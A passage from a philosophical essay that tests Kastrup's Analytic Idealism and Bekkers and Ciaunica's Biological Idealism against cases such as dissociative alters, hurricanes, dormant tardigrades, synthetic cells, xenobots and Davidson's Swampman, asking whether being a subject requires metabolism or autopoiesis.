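Conjoined twins raise a similar problem without any psychiatric dispute. The American twins Abby and Brittany Hensel have two heads, what looks like one body, and a shared bloodstream. Each mostly feels and controls her own side. Nobody doubts there are two subjects. A biologist could say there are also two organisms, because there are two brains and two hearts. But if we count two organisms because we have already counted two people, the number of organisms can't explain the number of people.

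The opposite mismatch also occurs, since one person's body contains trillions of self-producing cells. Red blood cells, the most numerous kind, aren't among these. They get energy from sugar but can no longer make new proteins, so they metabolize without being autopoietic.

Kastrup counts an amoeba as an alter. A white blood cell also crawls, senses bacteria and swallows them, so it is hard to see why only the amoeba should be a subject. Kastrup says that dissociation happens at the level of organisms with a unitary consciousness, and that because our experience is normally unified, we have no direct reason to think it is made up of smaller parts. That unity is a good reason to deny that a white blood cell's experiences are part of yours. It doesn't show that the cell has none, because you wouldn't have access to them if the cell were an alter.

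### The nested model

Bekkers and Ciaunica accept that the body contains separate centres and arrange them in a hierarchy. The Field of Existence is the outermost level. When part of the field becomes separate, it forms an organism, or "primary localization", which must look from outside like an autopoietic system. The organs and cells within the organism are further separations, each with its own metabolic boundary, and contribute to a collective self.

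This describes how the levels are arranged, but doesn't explain how trillions of small subjects contribute to a large one, or why the process stops at the organism. A honeybee colony controls its temperature, builds its comb from wax that the workers secrete, and raises new workers every few weeks in summer. If cells can be nested in a bee, bees may also be nested in a larger subject, but the model doesn't specify whether they are.

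Bekkers and Ciaunica could get a fuller explanation from the biologist Michael Levin, whose work they cite. Levin emphasizes gap junctions, channels that let electric current and small molecules pass directly from one cell to the next. Roughly, cells that share signals this freely can no longer distinguish their own signals from their neighbors', and begin to act as a unit. That might explain why your cells form one subject rather than many.

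However, it would do so by appealing to communication, not self-production. Two cells can each keep making their own membranes whether or not they exchange signals. So autopoiesis might explain why there are living cells, while the connections between them determine how many subjects there are. The relevant connections would also have to include more than gap junctions, since heart muscle is full of them, whereas most signalling between neurons in the adult cortex depends on chemicals that cross a small gap.

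Kastrup's dots and arrows have a different problem with nesting. Suppose there are 100 dots, and ten of them are a person. If we erase every arrow between six of her dots and the other four, we get three groups, of six, four and 90, side by side. Nothing in the diagram marks the six and the four as belonging to one person, because the group of ten no longer exists. Similarly, if your cells' experiences are completely cut off from yours, the diagram shows your cells beside you rather than as parts of you.

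We could represent nesting by leaving a few arrows between the six and the four, and none between them and the 90. This seems to describe the patients better, given the results on memory. But then being separate comes in degrees, whereas Bekkers and Ciaunica say that being a subject is all or nothing.

Clinical alters have no place in the hierarchy. They are neither organs nor cells, and they lack the metabolic boundaries that the model requires of anything nested in an organism. Yet in another appendix, Bekkers and Ciaunica praise Analytic Idealism for making sense of dissociative identity disorder, which they call a "natural analogy" for how one consciousness gives rise to many subjects. If clinical alters are subjects, then a subject can exist without a living boundary of its own. If they aren't, the disorder is not an example of one mind becoming several subjects, which is what idealists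 need it to be. Bekkers and Ciaunica prefer to avoid the words "alter" and "dissociation", partly because they suggest illness, but avoiding the words doesn't resolve the dilemma.

### Are clinical alters full subjects?

The simplest answer is that the alters are not separate subjects. B.T. would then be one woman whose sight, memories and sense of who she is change abruptly. The clinical evidence is consistent with this, and the memory experiments perhaps favour it. It would also simplify Kastrup's correlation, since each human body would have one subject in these cases too.

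But the disorder is Kastrup's main observed example of a mind dividing into several subjects. Without it, he can still describe such a division with dots and arrows, but he can't say we know it happens. The correlation between subjects and bodies would be stronger, but he would have less reason to think that a body is what dissociation looks like.

The constitutive account is weakened less, because the argument from entropy doesn't depend on psychiatry. But Bekkers and Ciaunica still adopt the picture of one field that gives rise to many subjects. Without dissociative identity disorder as an example, they would be describing what such a separation requires when the only examples are ordinary organisms, which the theory was meant to explain.

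They also can't compromise by calling clinical alters partial subjects, since they don't think partial subjects exist. Kastrup could, and this may be the most natural reading of the clinical evidence. But he would then have to give up the idea, encouraged by his comparison with unindexed database entries, that a boundary is either there or not.

### Brain activity as an appearance

Kastrup can instead keep clinical alters as subjects and say that brain activity is all the outward appearance they need, so each alter doesn't need a separate body. He comes close to this when he writes that metabolizing bodies are to universal consciousness as certain patterns of brain activity are to patients with the disorder.

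On this reply, however, only some alters look like metabolizing organisms, while others look like activity in part of an organism. A weaker correlation remains, because every known example still involves something alive. But if the same process can look like a whole animal in one setting and a change in blood flow in another, we should be less confident about what it would look like in a setting nobody has studied. The actors' roles also went with different brain activity, so Kastrup needs a pattern that occurs only where there are separate subjects, and nobody has found one.

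This reply is inconsistent with the constitutive account as it stands. A pattern of brain activity doesn't produce the neurons it occurs in, and the patient's body maintains those neurons whichever clinical alter is in control. If such a pattern is enough for a subject, a subject doesn't have to produce itself.

### Outer walls and partitions

Bekkers and Ciaunica could say that their condition applies only to the first division, in which an organism separates from the field. One living body could then hold off entropy for every subject inside it, and the boundaries between those subjects would not have to. Their text nearly allows this, since their claim about what *must* look like a living system is about the primary localization. They would only have to drop the requirement that everything nested within it also has a metabolic boundary.

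This reply seems to deserve more attention than the others because it is compatible with both the argument from entropy and the claim that clinical alters are subjects. But it gives up the constitutive claim, since B.T.'s clinical alters would be subjects that don't maintain themselves but depend on a body that does. It still allows the claim that every subject needs a living host, which could be nomically necessary.

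Bekkers and Ciaunica exclude a device that runs on ready-made parts because it never makes its own boundary. By that standard, they would have to exclude clinical alters too. If a clinical alter can be a subject while something else maintains it, they need another reason to exclude the device, and they would have to explain why the host must be alive.

Kastrup can restrict his claim to the first division without weakening its logic much, since he never said that a subject has to make its own boundary. But the restriction weakens his evidence. He uses clinical cases to support the idea that when universal consciousness divides, the result looks like a new living body. If clinicians have seen minds divide, they have seen it only inside bodies that were already alive, and no new body appeared.

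## Storms and dormant organisms: self-maintenance without life, life without metabolism

Clinical alters, if they are subjects, at least share a living body. Storms and dormant animals separate self-maintenance from life. A hurricane maintains itself although it isn't alive. A dried tardigrade, an animal about half a millimetre long, does nothing to maintain itself, but it starts moving again when someone adds water.

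### How a hurricane sustains itself

A hurricane runs on the difference in temperature between a warm sea and the cold air high above it. It usually starts from a cluster of thunderstorms over water of at least about 26°C, and then a cycle sets in:

1. Wind blowing over the sea evaporates water, and the vapour carries heat into the air.
2. The moist air spirals in towards low pressure at the centre. The earth's rotation gives it some spin, and it turns faster as it gets closer, like a skater pulling in her arms.
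3. Near the centre the air rises in a ring of cloud. Its vapour condenses into rain, which releases the heat that evaporation took up.
4. The heat makes the core of the storm warmer and lighter than the air around it, so the pressure at the surface falls.
5. Lower pressure draws air in faster, and the stronger wind evaporates more water.

At the top of the storm, about 15 km up, the air flows outwards and loses heat to space. In the 1980s, the meteorologist Kerry Emanuel showed that the whole cycle resembles an ideal heat engine. With the sea at about 300 kelvin and the outflowing air at about 200, at most (300 − 200)/300, or a third, of the heat can become wind energy. Friction constantly drains that energy, so the storm weakens soon after it moves over land or cold water and loses its supply of heat. While it has that supply, a storm can last longer than many adult insects live. Cyclone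 Freddy lasted 36 days in 2023, and by the end it contained hardly any of its original air.

A hurricane is still not autopoietic, because it gathers air and water that already exist and makes no lasting parts. It makes raindrops, and making them powers the updraught that makes more, but the drops fall out without building anything that holds the storm together. The storm also has no membrane, since its winds fade gradually with distance. It doesn't adjust its behaviour to sustain itself either. A bacterium that runs short of sugar changes how it swims, whereas a hurricane goes where the surrounding winds push it and stirs up cold water that weakens it.

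A flame comes closer to passing the test. When hydrogen burns, a loose hydrogen atom splits an oxygen molecule, and the fragments go on to split hydrogen molecules. The steps add up to this:

H + 3H₂ + O₂ → 3H + 2H₂O

Each free hydrogen atom that enters the flame's reaction yields three, and each of those can start the reaction again. So the flame turns raw matter into the components that keep it burning. It also takes in fuel, gives off waste and spreads. It fails the strict test only because nothing it makes forms a boundary.

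Flames are also a problem for Kastrup. If metabolism were just chemical activity that takes in fuel and keeps itself going, candle flames would be alters. He can exclude them by describing metabolism in terms of DNA and protein folding, but he then has to explain why those details matter to being a subject.

### The whirlpool as an image of a subject

A real whirlpool also fails the strict test, so it can't be one of the living vortices that Bekkers and Ciaunica contrast with passive ripples, although it isn't passive in the way a stone is.

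The whirlpool image need not match minds in every respect, but it is supposed to help us see why a subject must be alive. It shows instead that some patterns last only while something flows through them, which is equally true of hurricanes and flames. Someone who finds Biological Idealism plausible because of the whirlpool has accepted a picture that would also count storms as subjects.

Bekkers and Ciaunica also use the whirlpool to argue against simulated minds. They rightly point out that, unlike water swirling in a basin, a program that calculates the swirl is not a whirlpool. But whirlpools also form in oil, mercury and air. A whirlpool needs a moving fluid, but the kind of fluid matters little, and it doesn't have to be alive.

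They might reply that a storm's edge is arbitrary, as they think a stone's is. In their view, a subject must have a "self-sustaining, metabolic, and energetically defended boundary". The ring of cloud around a hurricane's eye sustains itself and takes a lot of energy to maintain. It is doubtful that the ring is "defended", since the storm can't respond to threats, but the clear difference is that the ring isn't metabolic. The argument from entropy was meant to settle whether a boundary has to be metabolic.

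Kastrup can still make the more modest point that a whirlpool has an outline although it is only water. He can say that a hurricane is a pattern in universal consciousness with no inner life of its own, though he has to base this on how little storms resemble animals.

### Did the atmosphere have a point of view?

Some writers with idealist sympathies allow that a storm could be a conscious subject. Essentia Foundation, which promotes idealism and has Kastrup as its executive director, has published two essays on this idea. *Conscious storms and the origin of life* (2021) suggests that the atmosphere of the early earth may have had a first-person perspective and made the first living things on purpose. Its sequel, *Mind may be older than we think* (2022), describes the earth as a subject whose mind looks, from outside, like electrical activity in the atmosphere. Such a subject would be a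 non-biological alter older than life.

The authors first use themselves as an example. Their brains follow physical laws that have no purpose, yet they wrote the essay on purpose. So a physical explanation of how life began wouldn't prove that no mind was involved. That seems right, but it only removes an objection. They still need a reason to think there was a mind.

In the 1950s, Stanley Miller and Harold Urey simulated lightning by passing sparks through a mixture of gases meant to resemble the early atmosphere, and obtained amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. MIT Technology Review (2021) describes a study of glass that formed when lightning hit the ground in Illinois in 2016. The glass contained 0.4% schreibersite, a mineral that could have supplied early life with soluble phosphorus. According to the Cockrell School of Engineering, researchers at the University of Texas at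 Austin and Harvard have also identified lightning as a potential source of the reactive carbon and nitrogen compounds that life needed. Lightning may well have helped cause life to begin, but that does not make it the author of life.

The essay relies on a conjecture to get from cause to author. Nobody knows what makes a brain conscious, so the essay treats it as plausible that a system physically or structurally similar to a brain is conscious too. It then lists similarities between brains and the atmosphere: both contain a lot of water, get their energy ultimately from the sun, consist of small units (cells or droplets), have two hemispheres, and build up electrical charge that they release suddenly.

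Some of these similarities are very weak. Many things contain a lot of water, including cucumbers. The atmosphere has two hemispheres only in the sense that the earth's rotation deflects winds in opposite directions north and south of the equator, which would happen on any rotating planet with winds. A nerve cell maintains its charge with pumps in its membrane, and a cloud droplet has none.

#### Brains and lightning by numbers

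The paper also cites the neuroscientist Michael Persinger, who found numerical matches between nerve impulses and lightning. R. Douglas Fields works through one of the calculations in BrainFacts' *Lightning in Your Brain*. Ten billion neurons firing once a second together release about 10⁻¹⁰ watts, which is about 10⁻⁷ watts per cubic metre in a brain of 1,330 cubic centimetres. All the lightning on earth releases about 10¹¹ watts, which is also about 10⁻⁷ watts per cubic metre when spread through a shell of air two kilometres thick.

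The match depends on an oddly low energy figure for the neuron. The calculation assigns each impulse 10⁻²⁰ joules, roughly the energy needed to move a single electron's charge across a tenth of a volt, but a real impulse moves millions of ions. A whole brain uses about 20 watts, or some 15,000 watts per cubic metre, which is more than a hundred billion times the power density in the calculation.

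The evidence that lightning flashes affect one another is better. An observer who watched twenty thunderstorms in New Mexico concluded in 1970 that flashes occurred at random. But a 1982 study found too many flashes within a fifth of a second of each other for them all to be independent. In 2006, Yair and colleagues reported that space-shuttle footage of six storm systems showed nearly simultaneous bursts of lightning in separate regions. They explained the bursts with a model from neuroscience, in which a cell gathers charge, leaks some of it and fires when the charge reaches a threshold.

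This suggests that storms can interact over a distance. However, the same model would describe many other things that fill up, leak and discharge. Some fireflies also flash in unison, but no one supposes that the swarm is a subject. A brain also has lasting connections that let yesterday's events affect what it does today, whereas a lightning channel disappears within about a second.

Finally, the essay compares brain rhythms with the Schumann resonances, faint electromagnetic waves that lightning sets off between the ground and the upper atmosphere. The lowest has a frequency of about 8 cycles per second, within the range of human brain waves. But that frequency depends on the earth's size, since light could circle the earth about 7.5 times in a second. The essay cites two studies in which people's brain activity varied along with the resonances. If the finding holds up, the atmosphere may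 affect brains, but that doesn't make it a brain, since the sun affects brains too.

#### Cosmic rays and living pions

The sequel proposes that the atmosphere perceived cosmic rays. The electric field in a thundercloud is typically 10,000 to 100,000 volts per metre, while air normally breaks down and lets a spark through only at about two million. Fast particles from a cosmic-ray shower could lower that threshold to around 200,000. This part of the argument has held up. Quanta Magazine (2026) quotes the atmospheric physicist Caitano da Silva, who sees a growing consensus that high-energy processes are critical to starting lightning.

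The paper compares a cosmic ray that sets off lightning to light that falls on a retina. But it also compares thunderclouds to spark chambers, an old type of particle detector, and nobody thinks a spark chamber sees anything.

They also argue that a neutral pion, a subatomic particle made of a quark and an antiquark, is a living organism. If enough energy pulls these apart, a new pair forms and there are two pions, which they liken to a bacterium dividing. They match four quantum states of the pion to the four possible nucleotide pairs in DNA, and the three "colours" of quarks to the three positions in a codon, a three-letter unit of DNA. But a neutral pion left to itself decays in about 10⁻¹⁶ seconds and does nothing to prevent this. If similarities like these are enough to make a pion alive, they could probably make almost anything conscious.

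The essay also has a problem specific to idealism. An idealist already believes that there is experience behind the storm, because she believes that there is experience behind everything. She needs evidence of a dissociative boundary. Synchronized lightning would at best show that distant parts of the atmosphere are connected to one another, not that they are cut off from the sea, the sunlight or anything else.

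The essay gives almost no reason to believe that the atmosphere is conscious, but it describes in fair detail a non-biological alter that is consistent with idealism itself. To argue that such an alter is impossible, and not just unsupported, an idealist needs a further premise about what subjects require.

### Organisms that stop

In 1959 the biologist David Keilin introduced the word "cryptobiosis", or hidden life, for a state in which an organism shows no visible sign of life and its metabolism is hardly measurable or has reversibly stopped. When a tardigrade dries out, it pulls in its legs and shrinks into a barrel-shaped form called a tun, with only a few per cent water left in its body. It can recover within hours of getting wet.

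In 1955, Pigoń and Węglarska found that tuns take up about one six-hundredth as much oxygen as active tardigrades. Even this small uptake may not all come from metabolism, because dry organic matter slowly reacts with oxygen whether or not it is alive.

Brine shrimp provide stronger evidence. Their embryos can stop developing inside a tough shell, forming cysts. The biologist James Clegg found no metabolism in dried cysts until they had taken up about 0.3 grams of water for each gram of dry material, and ordinary metabolism only at about 0.6 grams. He also kept wet cysts at room temperature without oxygen for four years, and some still hatched. He estimated that any metabolism during that time must have been tens of thousands of times slower than normal.

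Some organisms can survive even when their metabolism has effectively stopped, not just slowed. In 1950 the French biologist Paul Becquerel cooled dried organisms, including tardigrades, to less than a twentieth of a degree above absolute zero and later revived them. Metabolism requires molecules to move about and react, which they effectively can't do at that temperature.

Other organisms have recovered after much longer periods:

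| Organism | Conditions | Time dormant | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic tardigrades in moss | Frozen at −20°C | Just over 30 years | Record of when the moss was collected |
| Date palm seed from Masada, Israel | Dry | About 2,000 years | Radiocarbon in fragments of the seed's shell |
| Nematodes from Siberia | In permafrost | About 46,000 years | Radiocarbon in plant material from the same burrow |

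The nematode figure is the least certain. Shatilovich and colleagues, who described the worms in 2023, found them in an ancient rodent burrow and dated the plants in it, not the worms. The worms now in the laboratory are descendants that grew on modern food, so dating them wouldn't show how old the original worms were. If the original worms had somehow entered the burrow later, the plants' date, though correct, would overstate the worms' age.

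Becquerel's brief experiment is also better evidence than the worms' 46,000 years of dormancy that metabolism can stop. Natural radiation damages DNA over thousands of years, and in 2007 Sarah Stewart Johnson and colleagues found signs that bacteria in old permafrost had kept repairing theirs. The worms may have done some repair too, which would have required metabolism.

#### Does decay begin at once?

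Bekkers and Ciaunica write that if an organism's metabolism ceases, its structure "immediately begins to decay", because self-maintenance *is* its structure. They contrast this with computer hardware, which just stops running when the power goes off. Their description fits a hurricane well, since it starts to fall apart as soon as it loses its warm water. A tardigrade is more like the hardware, because its metabolism stops when it dries out and restarts when it is rehydrated.

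Defenders of the argument from entropy could reply that a tun, the dried and dormant form of a tardigrade, does begin to decay immediately, only slowly. Dried tardigrades do accumulate damage, and at room temperature few if any last much longer than ten years. But slow decay doesn't help the argument, which requires a boundary to dissolve unless something keeps working to maintain it, because the tun's boundary lasts for years without any such work.

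The tun lasts because many of its molecules can hardly move. As some animals dry out, they make a sugar called trehalose, or special proteins, which set like glass around the contents of their cells. Making these substances takes work, and so does repairing damage once the animals are wet again. Bekkers and Ciaunica could fairly point out that a tun depends on active self-maintenance before and after it is dry. During the dry years, however, it resists entropy much as a crystal does.

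### What happens to the subject?

Kastrup thinks that amoebae and plants are alters, so he can hardly exclude tardigrades. He, like Bekkers and Ciaunica, therefore has to say what happens to the subject while a dormant tardigrade's metabolism is stopped. The subject might cease to exist and come back, continue without metabolism, or need only the *capacity* to metabolize.

#### The subject ends and comes back

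If there is no subject in a dry tun but there is one again after rain, metabolism can still be what an alter looks like, because the two disappear and return together. Active self-maintenance can also still be necessary for a subject to exist.

The difficulty is to explain why the *same* subject should return, if it does. In 2015, Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco reported that they had trained young nematodes to remember a smell, preserved them at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, revived them and found that the worms still responded to the smell as trained worms do. Something in the inactive bodies must have preserved the training.

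A tidal whirlpool gives a rough idea of how this might work. The Corryvreckan whirlpool, off the west coast of Scotland, disappears when the tide turns. When the current picks up, a pinnacle of rock on the seabed makes it form again in the same place. Nobody has to maintain the whirlpool in between. But the rock that carries over from one tide to the next isn't a whirlpool.

In the same way, the tun would preserve whatever makes the revived tardigrade this subject rather than another. On Kastrup's account, the dry tun would be the appearance of activity belonging to no alter, like a stone. The tardigrade's mental contents would have rejoined universal consciousness, and adding a drop of water would somehow coincide with exactly those contents separating again. Kastrup can say this without contradiction, but he has no explanation for it.

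Frozen embryos also raise an ethical problem for Bekkers and Ciaunica. They say the reason we don't unplug a sleeping grandmother is that her "vortex" stays active even when she feels nothing. A frozen human embryo has no such activity, so any reason to keep its freezer running must be a different one. In July 2025, a woman in Ohio gave birth to a boy who had been a frozen embryo since 1994. If every self-producing organism is a subject, then there was a subject in 1994, none for about thirty years, and then one again. Many people will deny that an embryo of a few cells is a subject at all, but Bekkers and Ciaunica can't easily agree with them.

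#### The subject continues without metabolism

Alternatively, the subject might still exist in the dry tun, even if it experiences nothing. Kastrup could explain this naturally, since the gap between the alter's mental contents and the rest might remain while nothing is happening on either side.

But then metabolism is only what an *active* alter looks like. An inactive one can look like a speck of dust, so a thing's lack of metabolism no longer shows that it isn't a subject. We can tell that a dried tardigrade is dormant because it revives when we wet it, but we have no such test for a subject that has never been active in a way we recognize.

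Bekkers and Ciaunica can't accept this without giving up their condition. They say that in deep sleep the self persists as a "potentiality" for experience, and they might say the same of the tun. But on their account, metabolism sustains that potentiality during sleep. If the potentiality can persist without metabolism, a subject can exist without maintaining itself.

#### The capacity for metabolism is enough

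A biologist would probably count a tun as alive because it can become active again. An idealist could likewise say that an alter looks like a body that metabolizes or *could* metabolize.

"Could" needs some limits. A tun needs only water to revive, whereas a dead tardigrade would need someone to repair its molecules, and a dish of the right chemicals would need someone to assemble them. We can require that the structure already be complete, so that only ordinary conditions are missing. This includes the tun and excludes the dish, though some cases will be borderline, such as a tun so damaged that it revives for a minute and dies.

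This is a small change for Kastrup, who can add dormant bodies to those that seem to go with subjects. But he can no longer describe the appearance of an alter as an activity, because a structure that isn't doing anything would also count as an alter's appearance.

The change is larger for Bekkers and Ciaunica, because it removes the word "active" from their condition. They could instead say that a subject needs a body that has produced itself and can do so again. That would include the tardigrade and exclude hurricanes, and it would fit their separate requirement that a subject have a history of struggle. But resistance to entropy would no longer justify the condition, because hurricanes constantly resist entropy and would be excluded, while a dormant tardigrade would be included even during years when it did nothing to resist entropy. They would need another reason to require that a subject's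 body has produced itself.

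## Synthetic cells and life with another chemistry

A cell that chemists assembled from purified molecules would not have produced itself, as a tardigrade's body does before it dries out, but Kastrup's 2017 paper implies that the cell would still be a subject. On his view, nobody can create consciousness, because everything already consists of it, but an engineer could create a new alter by getting part of universal consciousness to dissociate from the rest. If alters look like metabolizing organisms, an engineer who succeeds will have made a metabolizing organism. The attempt to create an artificial consciousness is therefore an attempt at abiogenesis, the creation of life from non-life.

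This argument depends on the claim that *every* alter looks like an organism, but Kastrup's only evidence for it is the known cases. The equation also seems too broad. If clinical alters are subjects, as he thinks, then a hypnotist who led a patient to develop a new one would have created a subject without creating life. So the equation can hold only for alters that separate directly from universal consciousness.

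Under his argument, a synthetic cell could be conscious even though people made it on purpose and it has no parents. In a podcast interview, Demystifying Science's *Foundational Reality of Minds*, he predicts that people will create a private inner life, perhaps fairly soon, but that "it will look like a cell". He expects something like an amoeba first and perhaps a monkey one day, and he thinks the usual ethical questions would then apply.

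### Autopoiesis, not carbon

Bekkers and Ciaunica reach a similar conclusion from their own condition. They deny that a subject has to contain carbon. If a system based on silicon or sulfur really produced itself and its boundary, they would count it as a candidate subject, and as a new form of life instead of a machine. They know of no such system, and chemistry gives some reason to expect few. An animal that burns carbon compounds can breathe out the carbon dioxide because it is a gas, but silicon dioxide is a solid at the temperatures where animals live.

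In a later appendix, however, they list "a genuinely autopoietic system on a non-carbon substrate" among the findings that would count against their view. If such a system would satisfy their condition, it can't count against them, because only a subject that wasn't autopoietic could refute the claim that every subject is. A self-producing silicon system would refute the claim that life needs carbon, which they don't make, so the item is probably a slip. But it is one of only two examples they give there, and the other concerns a person whose brain has gradually become silicon.

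Kastrup is stricter about chemistry. In the interview, he grants that machines could one day repair themselves, build more machines and perhaps evolve on another planet without any inner life. He recognizes life by particular processes, such as burning ATP, copying genes into RNA and folding proteins. So if engineers built a silicon system that produced itself, Bekkers and Ciaunica would have to seriously consider whether it was a subject, while Kastrup would see no reason to.

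It is hard to say how much of this chemistry Kastrup should insist on. Many biological molecules could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, and life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. Chemists have made mirror-image proteins that can copy mirror-image DNA. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against building a whole mirror bacterium, partly because our immune systems might not recognize it. Such a bacterium would use mirror ATP, which no known organism does, but it would be odd to deny for that reason that it was an alter. If Kastrup agrees, then being an alter depends on how the molecules work together, not on exactly which molecules they are. He would then need a reason to accept mirror-image life but exclude life with less familiar chemistries.

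### From minimal bacteria to robots

In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium with 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow on its own in the laboratory. They designed its genome on a computer by paring down a natural one, made the DNA chemically, and put it into a living cell of a related species. This was not abiogenesis, since the recipient cell was already alive. A later version with 19 of the removed genes restored divides about every two hours.

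Other groups start without a living cell. In 2001, a Japanese team purified the ribosomes (the structures that build proteins), enzymes and other molecules that *E. coli* needs to make proteins, and mixed them in a test tube. When someone adds DNA, the mixture makes the proteins that the DNA codes for. Christophe Danelon's group in Delft put such mixtures inside fatty bubbles, which then copied a short piece of DNA (2018) and made some of the lipids found in membranes (2020). Getting a bubble to make everything it contains, including new ribosomes, has proved much harder.

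The mixture is a problem for Kastrup even without the bubble. In an open tube, it uses ATP, copies genes into RNA and makes proteins that fold. Presumably he doesn't think the tube is an alter, so these processes can't be enough for being one. He could add, as he does when the interviewers press him, that an organism also grows and gives itself its form, but that brings him closer to autopoiesis.

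Some bubbles are much simpler. In 1994, Pier Luigi Luisi's group in Zurich described bubbles with walls of fatty acid. The walls sped up a reaction that turned a supplied ingredient into more fatty acid, which formed more bubbles. In 2025, Juan Pérez-Mercader's group at Harvard reported bubbles made of molecules that no organism uses. Under green light, these grew and produced new bubbles.

Xenobots are clusters of cells from embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. For the first ones, in 2020, a researcher carved skin and heart-muscle cells by hand into shapes that a computer had selected. Others later formed by themselves from skin cells and swam with tiny beating hairs. In 2021, their makers reported that xenobots in a dish of loose frog cells push the cells into piles, some of which become new xenobots.

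*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that grow from Truss Links, motorized bars with a magnet at each end. An operator controlled the bars from a keyboard. In the main experiment, six bars crawled together to form a star and a triangle, which joined, crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a slope.

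| System | What it makes for itself | What it is given |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal bacterium | Its proteins and ribosomes, and copies of its DNA | Amino acids, fatty acids, cholesterol and vitamins; originally also a genome and a cell to put it in |
| Bubble of purified molecules | Some proteins, some lipids, copies of a short piece of DNA | Its ribosomes, its first enzymes and the fuel it runs on |
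| Fatty-acid bubble | More fatty acid for its wall | The ingredient that turns into fatty acid |
| Xenobot | Its movement and often its shape; its cells make their own proteins | Living cells, with a supply of yolk |
| Truss robot | Its arrangement of bars | Motors, magnets, charged batteries and commands |

### Which parts may be ready-made?

Bekkers and Ciaunica require a subject to make its components from "raw matter", and they exclude systems that maintain themselves with "pre-fabricated parts". Taken literally, this requirement would exclude adult humans, who can't make nine of the amino acids in their proteins and have to eat them. It would also exclude the sea slug *Elysia chlorotica*, which uses parts far more elaborate than a Truss Link. The slug sucks chloroplasts, the structures that carry out photosynthesis, out of algae and keeps them working inside its own cells for months.

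A better test would be whether a system makes its own machinery for making parts. You eat amino acids, but your ribosomes join them into proteins, and ribosomes contain proteins that earlier ribosomes made. The slug also makes its own ribosomes, though it doesn't make its chloroplasts. Wyder and colleagues compare their bars, called Truss Links, to the roughly 20 amino acids from which cells build countless proteins, but no arrangement of Truss Links makes a new Truss Link. Their paper's definition of robot metabolism requires the material a robot takes in to consist of robots or robot parts, which is what Bekkers and Ciaunica forbid.

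By this rule, the minimal bacterium is autopoietic, and the bubbles of purified molecules will be too if they ever make all their own machinery. *Sukunaarchaeum*, a microbe that Ryo Harada and colleagues described in 2025, is probably autopoietic as well. Judging by its genome, it can copy its DNA and make proteins but has almost none of the genes for ordinary metabolism, so it presumably gets nearly everything else from a host. It seems to be nearly the reverse of a red blood cell, since it produces itself with hardly any metabolism of its own.

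The wall of a fatty-acid bubble produces more wall, so the bubble seems to qualify as autopoietic. Luisi called such bubbles autopoietic, but in 2004 he and the philosopher Michel Bitbol argued that they aren't alive, because a living thing must also be able to adapt its chemistry to new circumstances. Bekkers and Ciaunica can say that autopoiesis is necessary for being a subject but not sufficient, but they also say that whether something is a subject depends on whether it has an autopoietic boundary. Unless they add a further condition, they seem to be committed to counting fatty-acid bubbles as subjects.

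Their rule also excludes systems that run on an "externally-designed control loop". People designed the minimal bacterium's genome, or at least chose which genes to keep. But the bacterium copies that genome itself. In 2023, Jay Lennon's group at Indiana University reported that a minimal strain had evolved for 2,000 generations and regained the fitness it lost when researchers removed genes. If bacteria are subjects at all, it would be strange to exclude these cells because people designed their ancestors' DNA. Whether a system counts as a subject should depend on whether it now makes and maintains its own controls.

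With these corrections, the rule doesn't exclude machines as such. In 1980, a NASA study group sketched a 100-tonne factory that would mine the moon's soil and build a copy of itself within a year. The engineers expected it to import a few per cent of its parts from Earth, such as microchips, which they called "vitamin parts". Because these chips would control the machinery, the factory wouldn't make all of its own production machinery. If it could also make the chips and build and repair its own outer wall, it would meet Bekkers and Ciaunica's test for autopoiesis.

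### Grown or assembled?

In the interview, Demystifying Science's hosts ask Kastrup whether cells could combine into a larger subject. He answers that multicellular organisms "grow. They are not assembled." He says he is still the single cell he was at conception, only more complicated inside. One host mentions slime moulds, whose separate cells crawl together when food runs short. Kastrup replies that colonies exist, but a colony isn't one organism.

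By this reasoning, a carved xenobot would be a colony and not a single alter. Bekkers and Ciaunica instead call it a unified organism and explain its ability to move around by saying that it is a subject. But it is unclear how a xenobot passes their test, since it is built of ready-made cells. Each cell produces itself, so perhaps they think the cluster inherits this from its cells. A crowd of people doesn't become a self-producing organism in that way, so Bekkers and Ciaunica would need to explain how the frog cells differ.

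Kastrup's rule has difficulty with chimeras, animals that form when two embryos fuse. He describes a chimeric cat as two organisms that got "scrambled". But in 2002, doctors in Boston described a woman whose genetic tests suggested she wasn't the mother of two of her sons. She had developed from two embryos that fused in the womb, and nobody supposes she was two people. So one subject can come from cells that joined. Kastrup also expects the first artificial subject to be a cell that people made from non-living ingredients, so he can't think that being assembled always prevents something from being a subject.

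### A cell assembled this morning

Bekkers and Ciaunica treat history as a separate condition. They hold that a subject must have grown through a struggle to stay alive, beginning from what they call "Square One". They intend this to exclude things manufactured in finished form.

Suppose chemists assemble a cell that matches a minimal bacterium molecule for molecule. It immediately starts to feed, repair its membrane and make ribosomes. It is autopoietic but has no history of struggle, so it doesn't meet the condition for being a subject. Within two hours it divides in two. The daughters grew from a living cell, so they seem to meet the condition. They would then be subjects although their parent never was, even if all three had the same structure and did the same things.

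Perhaps the parent cell acquires a history during the morning. But a history builds up gradually, and Bekkers and Ciaunica think being a subject is all or nothing. They would have to say that the cell becomes a subject at some moment between nine and eleven, though nothing special happens to it then.

They use the word "swampman" for the kind of thing they want to exclude. It comes from a thought experiment that the philosopher Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical duplicate of him, which walks home and seems to recognize his friends. Davidson argued that Swampman wouldn't mean anything by his words, because he had never learned them. This is a claim about meaning, and it doesn't show that Swampman would feel nothing.

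Davidson's Swampman has a beating heart, heals when cut, and will starve if he doesn't eat, so Bekkers and Ciaunica's description of a swampman as a "momentary functional simulation" doesn't fit him. He produces himself from his first second but has no past, so he meets one of their two conditions and not the other.

Their other claims imply that Swampman is a subject, whereas under the history condition he isn't. They say that a perfect physical replica of a brain would be a subject if it was itself alive and autopoietic, and that a being with the same atoms as a human but no inner life is impossible.

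The history condition is the one to give up. Bekkers and Ciaunica think that pain is identical to the bodily activity that is its outward appearance. When Swampman stubs his toe, his nerves and brain do exactly what yours would. If that activity could occur without pain because he lacks the right history, it wouldn't be identical to pain. The argument from entropy doesn't support the condition either, since it concerns only what maintains a boundary now.

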